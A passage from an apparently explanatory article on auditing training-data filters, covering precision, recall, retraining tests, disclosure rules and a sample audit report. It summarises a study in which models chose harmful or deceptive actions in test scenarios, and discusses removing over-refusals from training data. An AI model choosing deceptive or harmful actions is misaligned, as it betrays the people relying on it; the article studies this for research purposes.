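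The prompt is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so the team trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels. Its precision was 88% and its recall 81%, measured against the prompt's labels instead of the experts'. It found only 44% of the pages that the prompt marked as toxic for hate and violence. In the paper's only test of HarmFormer against human labels, which used short texts from OpenAI instead of web pages, its precision was 64% and its recall 84%.

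### What remains after filtering

Mendu and colleagues also used the prompt to compare unfiltered pages from Common Crawl with C4 and with FineWeb, a newer filtered dataset.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
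| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 has much less sexual content than Common Crawl, but about as much hate and illegal activity. One would expect this from a word list made up largely of sexual words, although C4's other cleaning steps also changed the mix. Those steps probably explain why topical pages are twice as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, even though the word list removes some of them. For example, quality filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of news and health pages.

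These percentages also limit the precision of filters that remove a fixed share of pages. *Apertus*, for example, applied its 5% rule to English pages from FineWeb. If 3.9% of those pages are toxic, at most 78% of the pages removed under that rule would be toxic, even with a perfect classifier.

### Checking one model against another

Maini and colleagues checked their safety classifiers against GPT-4o-mini's scores for pages they had held back from training. Their combined classifier found 95% of the pages with a score of 1 or more and 75% of those with a score of 3 or more. The profanity-check filter found 3% and 9% respectively, and Meta's Llama Guard found 10% and 26%. The researchers conclude that existing filters do very badly at this task.

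Part of that gap comes from the definition of harmful content. GPT-4o-mini's instructions assigned 1 point to a passing reference to alcohol and 2 points to mild financial advice without a disclaimer, neither of which a profanity filter is designed to find. The comparison shows that profanity-check is a poor substitute for this scoring scheme, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous text the filter misses.

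A filter can also achieve high recall by flagging too much. Of all the models tested, Llama 3.1-8B found the most pages with a score of 3 or more, at 78%, but it often gave a 4 or a 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. Smaller models made stranger mistakes. One gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". The paper does not report how many pages the human reviewers read or how often they agreed with GPT-4o-mini.

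A later audit found that the project's classifier has very low precision on a different dataset. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used it to score Dolma 3, the pretraining data for the Olmo 3 models, then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 of the documents that had received a 5, the most severe score. Claude confirmed the score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as harmless. Typical false positives were domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Claude also lowered the score of 98% of the documents with a 4.

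Claude may be more lenient than human coders, and nobody checked its scores by hand, but it is hard to imagine a codebook that would rate source code as severely harmful. The classifier's developers deliberately favored recall, and severe pages are so rare that even a small false positive rate is enough for false positives to far outnumber them. Registration records and source code were probably also rare in the web pages that Maini and colleagues used for testing. The audit doesn't contradict the high recall they reported, because Minder and colleagues rescored only documents with a score of 3 or more and so could not check what the classifier had missed.

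### Lost text and missed harm

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. They argue that a model trained without text by and about minorities will work less well for those people in tasks such as translation and search. The same argument applies to medicine and history. A filter that flags body parts removes advice for patients, and one that flags violence removes records of atrocities. Maini and colleagues discuss the caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A model that never saw pages like this would know less about what happened.

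Two students read 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues. Their reason for keeping a sentence was practical information in 76 cases, a political viewpoint in 54, and the representation of a group in 37.

However, harmful text left in the data can affect the model. Maini and colleagues argue that safety training mostly hides harmful things a model learned in pretraining. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) offers some evidence from a small training set in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the model significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less. In that experiment, the model seems to have become less capable because it had less text, and less biased because the removed text was toxic.

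Existing filters also miss text that people would remove. All four filters in the study by Stranisci and colleagues passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets that a student said might invite people to use the drug. But the students' judgments don't give a clear standard for what to remove. They chose to remove some advertisements for sex work because the wording treated women as goods, but to keep others because sex workers might otherwise be invisible in the data.

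The case for deleting is strongest for pornography and spam. Classifiers find sexual content fairly well, and there is so much of it that a few misses or mistakes matter little. The case is weakest for hateful content, where filters are least accurate and the pages they wrongly remove are often about the people the filter is supposed to protect. Wrongly removing a page also does more harm when few similar pages are left. The web has many explanations of how to treat a wart, but C4 had fewer than half a million pages in African American English before the word list removed two in five of them.

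Deleting the documents with the most severe scores in the Dolma 3 audit would be a poor trade, because it would remove about 36 less serious documents for every severe one. It would make sense only if keeping a severe document did at least 36 times as much damage as losing an average less serious one. Many of the less serious documents were spam and would be little loss, but others were safety data sheets, which a model needs to answer questions about dangerous chemicals.

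Some developers change flagged text instead of deleting it. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite pages with lower scores as lessons or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive, although their early attempts often left out important details. In the BabyLM experiment, rewriting toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias much less than deleting them did. Minder and colleagues kept the flagged documents and inserted comments on the values involved, averaging 53 tokens each. If a filter flags a safety data sheet by mistake, this method adds an unnecessary comment, but the model can still learn from the rest of the sheet.

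## Whether retraining a model can validate a filter

Some developers judge a filter by training one model on the original data and another on the filtered data, then comparing how the two behave. If the second model refuses less or answers fewer questions about weapons correctly, they conclude that the filter found the text responsible for the first model's behavior. This test doesn't require labeling text by hand, and it measures the result that developers usually care about.

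If a retrained model refuses less, that doesn't show the filter was precise, because the filter may also have removed a lot of other text. Suppose most of the refusals in a dataset are responses to questions about chemistry. A filter that deletes every response mentioning a chemical would probably make the retrained model refuse less, even if human coders judged only one in ten of the deleted responses to be refusals, a precision of 10%.

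Retraining can also make a good filter look ineffective. If a filter removes every refusal from the fine-tuning data, the model may still refuse because the web text used in pretraining contained refusals.

### What a model learns from the remaining text

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted content. They knew the language of every story, so they could simulate filters with exact miss rates. The models got much better at predicting Spanish when even a small share of it stayed in the data. In this setting, retraining is a demanding test of recall, because a filter that missed much Spanish would clearly fail.

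However, the amount of unwanted text that remains affects the model, and that amount depends on the dataset's size as well as the filter's recall. By the study's figures, a filter with 99% recall would leave about 7 million tokens of Spanish. In a dataset ten times as large with the same proportion of Spanish, it would leave about 70 million.

A second experiment tried to remove biology from Wikipedia. One filter removed only the articles that an automatic classifier had labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The stricter filter left the model worse at predicting biology articles, so the model had been learning some biology from neighbouring topics. A person checking which articles are about biology would prefer the first filter, even though the stricter one did better in the retraining test.

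Models can also learn from fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. They filtered medical text out of pretraining data by removing either whole documents or single tokens, with a separate classifier for each. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on its own test, and the token classifier had 0.89 on its own. But after document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts tokens, and they don't show how large the difference between the filtered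 models would be.

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In larger models, lowering the filter's threshold to remove far more text made up for inaccurate labels, but it also reduced the models' other knowledge somewhat. A strong effect after retraining could therefore come from an accurate filter or from an inaccurate one that removes a lot of text.

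### Anthropic's weapons filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it.

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples judges it |
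| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks it against written rules |
| Fine-tuned loss comparison | A model trained on harmful documents predicts it much better than the original model does |
| Prompted loss comparison | The same, but the model only sees harmful documents in its prompt |
| fastText | A simple, cheap classifier looks at its words and word pairs |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely it mentions listed names |

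The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For harmful documents, a version of Claude without safety training answered questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. For harmless ones, Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on these documents, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers also read samples of flagged text and judged them correctly flagged, which is evidence about precision but not recall.

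Running the prompted classifier on all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the fine-tuned one. They then retrained models with three filters: the fine-tuned classifier alone, that classifier plus the list of names, and a two-step version that added the prompted classifier. Adding the list of names did not consistently help. The two-step filter failed, since the model trained with it scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Retraining is worth doing because, in this case, it revealed a problem that did not show up in the F1 scores.

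When the fine-tuned classifier alone filtered the training data, the model's accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on ordinary tests, including science, code and prose, did not fall significantly.

Two-thirds of the lead remained after filtering, but this doesn't mean the filter missed two-thirds of the harmful text. The model may have learned some answers from ordinary chemistry text, or guessed them from the way the options were written. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

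### What *Deep Ignorance* found after training

*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to different degrees. The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter used the classifier to recheck the list's matches, and an extra-weak version raised the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5.

EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, publishes results for each version. The table covers models trained with the same filter in both stages. Both biology tests leave out some questions that are easy to guess or don't fit the format. Random guessing scores 25% on each test. In the second test, the model rates each answer without being shown the others.

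| Filter | Removed from final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak | 4.96% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Strong | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The strong filter removed almost twice as many final-stage documents as the weak one, but the biology scores are nearly the same. Each test has about 900 to 1,100 questions, so a score could be off by about 3 points either way. Retraining can't distinguish these two filters, although human coders probably could. The word list's precision was only 58% or 44%, depending on which of the paper's labelled test sets was used, and the classifier was meant to remove false positives. The extra-weak filter had roughly 60% of the strong filter's effect while removing about a ninth as many documents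 from the main stage.

The steady scores on general tests don't show that the filters were precise either. Even with the classifier's check, the filters removed documents such as a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. A filter can remove many pages like these without lowering a model's score on a general test.

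The researchers did rule out one other explanation for the low biology scores, that filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 more documents in that format. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

*Deep Ignorance* argues from these results that the filters' recall must be high enough, since scores fell close to the level of guessing. It acknowledges that nobody measured the filters' error rates on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would be too difficult. The argument is reasonable for text that helps to answer these particular questions. But the filter's word list came from a collection that includes papers used to write the questions, so dangerous text on other subjects could pass the filter without raising the score. *DETER* (2026),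 which describes a method for suppressing medical knowledge, warns of a similar problem with its own test sets. The classifier that selected its training data also defined some of those sets, so both may miss the same material.

Filtering has worked less well against toxicity, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because toxicity is a tendency and doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents. If so, retraining would be an especially poor test of filters for refusals and moralizing, which are also tendencies.

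### The word list in *Alignment Pretraining*

One study that filtered for a tendency did find a large effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because they were trained on text about AI systems behaving badly. They removed documents about AI using a word list chosen to prioritize recall. It flagged any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one from several negative groups, which include "dangerous" and "goals". The list would therefore flag a page about electrical transformers, or a report on a robot football match that mentions goals.

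The researchers labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 7.88% in the next.

If the documents were a fresh random sample, catching all 230 would be strong evidence of high recall. A filter with 98.7% recall would catch 230 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.987^230 ≈ 0.05), so recall would be above about 98.7% with 95% confidence.

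These 529 documents give no such assurance, because the list was required to catch all of them. Most also came from AI safety writing or from web pages with science fiction terms, which a word list probably catches more easily than other text.

They then trained a model on the filtered data and gave it scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one. On questions based on articles, it chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. On questions based on a textbook, the rates were 22% and 40%.

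Something in the removed text clearly mattered, but it is hard to say what, because the list removed technology news and machine-learning tutorials as well as stories about evil machines. Another experiment in the study casts some doubt on the stories as the main cause. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, equal to about 1% of the training data, bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions but stayed at 40% on the textbook questions, where filtering had made the larger difference. The training data may already have contained so many such stories that adding more made no difference, or other removed text may have been responsible.

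The result also depends on when researchers test the model. After they added documents about well-behaved AI and then trained the models as assistants, the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely stopped differing. The list had removed the same documents as before, but someone who tested only the finished models might conclude that it had removed nothing important.

### Comparing with matched removals

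A better experiment also trains two comparison models, each on data with the same number of other texts removed. For the first, the removed texts are chosen at random. For the second, they cover the same topics as the flagged texts, but coders found that they do not contain the target content. The scores below are invented, for a filter meant to remove dangerous biology.

| Documents removed | Score on dangerous biology |
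|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 50,000 at random | 45% |
| 50,000 on harmless biology | 40% |
| 50,000 flagged by the filter | 35% |

The filter lowered the score by 10 points, but removing harmless biology lowered it by 5, so as much as half of the filter's effect could come from losing biology in general. A refusal filter that also deletes helpful answers on sensitive topics could have the opposite problem. Losing those answers might make the model refuse more, so the filter could look weaker than it would if it deleted only refusals.

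The comparison texts need to match in more than number. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, matched sentences on length and average word frequency. It built a second comparison group from the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with its test questions. For fine-tuning data, an auditor could match responses on length, topic and source dataset.

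*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* included a control of this kind when it compared removing toxic sentences with removing the same number of harmless ones. The three larger studies controlled for the amount of text but not fully for its topic:

- Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that both models in each pair trained on the same number of examples.
- Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of documents they had kept.
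- *Deep Ignorance* came closest to matching topics. In the final stage, its weak filter replaced removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

None of the three trained a model that lost only harmless documents on the same topics. EleutherAI points out that its models had identical training apart from the filtered data, which allows causal claims about filtering. Comparing the models shows the effect of each filter as a whole, but not which of the removed documents caused it.

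A matched control takes at least one more training run, and each run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Reading a sample of documents takes far fewer resources, and some researchers who remove grammatical constructions from training data do this before they retrain. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers read 1,000 sentences that might still contain a type of question they had tried to remove, and found no such questions. A manual check for *Under the Influence* (2026) showed that a filter based on the dictionary forms of words had low recall, so the researchers switched to matching the words as written.

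## What an audit should report about removed data

Outsiders can rarely check a filter by reading what it removed, because few developers publish the removed text or even the rule that selected it. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for both in 55 technical reports, mostly about models that ranked high on public leaderboards. They searched each report for seven words, including "filter", "toxic" and "bias", to learn how developers had handled harmful text in pretraining data.

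### What developers publish

The survey found eight strategies. The last column counts the models under each one, and a few models appear more than once.

| Strategy | How it works | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | 7 |
| Document seeding | Choose web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | 5 |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble a trusted collection | 5 |
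| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a classifier scores as harmful | 4 |
| Rule-based | Remove text that matches a word list or another fixed rule | 3 |
| URL blacklist | Remove pages from listed websites | 1 |
| Human in the loop | Have people help choose sources or label text | 3 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | 4 |
| None mentioned | | 10 |

The survey lists only six of the 37 models as filtered with a toxicity classifier, a rule or a URL blacklist. For ten others, including DeepSeek-V3, it lists no reported filtering strategy. At least one of the ten, GPT-4, is misclassified, because OpenAI's report describes using classifiers and a word list to reduce erotic text in its pretraining data. The developers of the other nine may have filtered their data without describing it.

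Most developers don't release the scripts that would let someone repeat their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier think openness has declined since Google's C4 came out in filtered and unfiltered versions. Recent reports often follow a documentation template but describe the filtering in a sentence or two. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", without details of either. The newest reports in the survey date from 2024, and some later papers are much more open. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, gives its threshold and the share of documents each filter removed.

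### What the rules ask for

The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about their training data, and dataset creators can also use a well-known voluntary questionnaire. Neither the legal requirements nor the questionnaire covers a filter's error rates.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has one field for filtering, which covers only measures against illegal content. It lists blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, but companies need only describe their measures in general terms and can leave out trade secrets. The field also excludes "data selection practices", so a company that deleted refusals to make its model more helpful would probably have nothing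 to report there. Companies report only the size of their data after filtering, in ranges as wide as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so readers can't work out how much a filter removed.

Developers give different amounts of detail in this field. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes similar wording from Microsoft because readers can't tell whether Microsoft took the action. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, names the model behind its toxicity classifier and links to the classifier's training data and the filtering code. It doesn't give a threshold, a count of removed documents or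 an error rate.

The lab also grades the summaries from A+ to F. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. Apertus 1.5 has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+. A good grade isn't evidence that a filter is accurate. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the grades depend on how well a company has completed and published the template. Two of the first five summaries graded got full marks for the section on data processing, which doesn't cover how often a filter is wrong.

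California's rule covers more kinds of filtering but requires even less detail. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, and for what purpose. This includes fine-tuning data, so a developer who deleted refusals should mention it, but one sentence could be enough. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

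The voluntary questionnaire, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), is the most useful of the three for checking a filter. It asks dataset creators to describe any removal of items, and to link to the raw data and the cleaning software if they are available. Anyone with the raw data can compare it with the filtered version to find what was removed, as Willison did for WizardLM.

### Describing the filter

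An audit report should start with the coders' definition of the behaviour, including how it treats difficult cases such as clarifying questions. Readers who define refusal differently can then tell which errors they would count differently.

The report should also identify the filter precisely enough for someone else to run it. For a word list, that means the full list, its version and the matching rules. For a classifier, it means the model, its version and the threshold, and also the prompt if the classifier is a general language model. The prompt alone would not be enough, because Mendu and colleagues' prompt worked far worse with other models than with GPT-4o.

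Readers also need to know what the filter deletes when it finds a match, and how much data there was before and after filtering. The counts should cover both texts and tokens, because a filter may remove mostly long texts, as C4's word list did. Records lost for other reasons, such as formatting errors, need a separate count.

For a word list, the report should also give the number of texts each entry matched and the number matched by that entry alone. Deleting an entry would put the second group back in the data. Suppose that 12,500 of the 50,000 responses removed in the million-response example matched only "I'm sorry". Coders read 100 of these and find 25 refusals. Most of the others are sympathetic answers that begin "I'm sorry to hear that". Deleting the entry would put back about 3,100 refusals and 9,400 other responses. Precision would rise from 60% to 72%, and recall would fall from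 76% to 68%. Anyone willing to accept the extra refusals to keep the other responses could delete the entry without another audit.

### Describing the errors

The report should state who coded the texts, whether the coders could see the filter's decisions, and how well they agreed before settling their differences. It should give the level of agreement separately for the removed and kept samples. In this invented example, two coders read the 400 removed and 1,000 kept responses.

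| | Removed sample | Kept sample | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coders marked a refusal | 223 | 7 | 230 |
| Only one coder did | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| Neither did | 144 | 986 | 1,130 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The combined kappa is higher than either separate kappa because combining the samples adds many easy cases to each. It hides the weak agreement on the kept sample, where disputes matter most. Recall would be 82% if none of the seven disputed responses in the kept sample were refusals, and 69% if all of them were.

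The report should give precision from the removed sample and recall from both samples, with confidence intervals and the counts behind them. A recall of 76% looks much less certain when readers can see that the estimate depends on 10 refusals found in 1,000 kept responses.

The audit should then break the errors down by topic, language and the groups the texts discuss. Suppose 50 of the 400 removed responses in the sample are about mental health, and only 10 of those 50 are refusals. Precision on that topic is 20%, with an interval from 10% to 34%. The filter would have deleted about 5,000 ordinary answers about mental health. If the dataset had only 20,000 responses on the subject, the filter would have removed a quarter of them by mistake.

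A filter may also do badly on types of text that its developers never tested. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes running a classifier built for modern web text on a collection that includes digitized historical documents. The classifier gave higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters, and it seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". A filter may do badly on untested languages too. Apertus 1.5 was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, but the project that supplied the training data for its toxicity filter built its own classifier for only nine. The Swiss summary doesn't state which languages the Apertus filter covers.

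Small samples limit how far an audit can break down its results. The kept sample contained only ten refusals, too few to estimate recall for each topic, and auditors should state this in the report. Coders could estimate precision by topic by reading 40 removed responses on each of ten topics, but a precision of 60% on one topic would then have a confidence interval from 43% to 75%.

Finally, auditors should share some of the removed texts. The most useful are those they coded, with each coder's original labels, because readers can then apply their own definition and recalculate the results.

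### A completed report

This model report uses the figures from the million-response example. The other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | A response that wholly or partly declines the request; clarifying questions don't count |
| Filter | Refusal list 1.2, with all 48 phrases attached; ignores capitals, matches whole words, needs one match |
| Unit removed | The response and its request |
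| Responses | 1,000,000 before, 950,000 after |
| Tokens | 300 million before, 291 million after |
| Records lost for other reasons | None |
| Hits per entry | Full counts attached; 12,500 responses matched only "I'm sorry" |
| Coders | Two, who could not see the filter's decisions; codebook attached |
| Agreement | Kappa of 0.83 on removed responses and 0.66 on kept ones |
| Precision | 60% (55% to 65%), from 240 refusals in 400 removed responses |
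| Recall | 76% (61% to 88%), using 10 refusals in 1,000 kept responses |
| Weakest topic | Mental health, with a precision of 20% (10% to 34%) |
| Not measured | Recall by topic; any language except English |
| Access | The 1,400 coded responses, without personal details; the full removed set on request |

Without such a report, the developer might write only that "refusals were removed", even though about 9,500 refusals remain and about 20,000 of the removed responses were not refusals. Readers would probably assume that the filter removed all the refusals and little else.

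The numbers support a more limited claim: "The filter reduced refusals from about 4% of responses to about 1%, and also removed about 20,000 other responses." The filter still worked much better than chance. Deleting 50,000 responses at random would have removed only about 2,000 refusals, compared with the filter's 30,000.

### Objections to reporting this much

Each coder would need about 23 hours to read the 1,400 responses at one minute each. A company that trains large models can spare that time, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer who shares a dataset.

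A smaller audit is still worthwhile. Reading 100 removed and 300 kept responses would take less than seven hours. If coders found the same shares of refusals, the interval for precision would be about 50% to 70%, and the interval for recall about 52% to 94%. The audit would measure precision fairly well but recall poorly. Stratified sampling would help if the auditor had some idea where the missed refusals are.

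The time coders need is a much stronger objection when the target is very rare. If one kept document in 100,000 contains dangerous instructions, coders would have to read about 300,000 random documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours. In such cases the developer should report precision and state that recall is unknown.

Some companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the California law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI's argument concerns which datasets a company uses and how it uses them. A filter's precision and recall reveal little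 about either, but its exact word list or threshold reveals more about how the company selects data. A company could publish error rates and keep the word list and threshold private, but outsiders then couldn't spot bad entries such as "September 2021".

Publishing the removed text can be dangerous, and more so when the filter is precise, because a precise filter for weapons information gathers material that someone would otherwise have had to search for. Publishing only the web addresses of the removed pages would not solve this, because readers could look them up. For this kind of material, an independent auditor could read a sample on the developer's computers and publish only the counts. Developers should not share illegal material, such as images of child abuse, even with approved researchers.

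This objection is much weaker for refusals and moralizing. Most refusals contain nothing harmful, although the requests might, and the auditor would need to remove personal details from some. Researchers have even published offensive text for this kind of work. *Detoxifying the Commons* announced the release of 2 million text samples labelled for five types of harmful content, along with a classifier trained to detect it.

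The last objection is that people could use a published list to evade the filter. A spammer or propagandist who wants to influence future models could avoid the listed words, and a table of recall by topic would show where the filter is weakest. But publishing a list can't change a finished dataset, and people who wrote ordinary refusals had no reason to hide them. Developers could therefore publish the list used for a finished dataset and keep their current one private. This works poorly if the two lists are nearly the same, so there is a good case for keeping a list secret while the filter is still in use against people trying to evade it. Even then, the developer can publish the filter's overall precision and recall.
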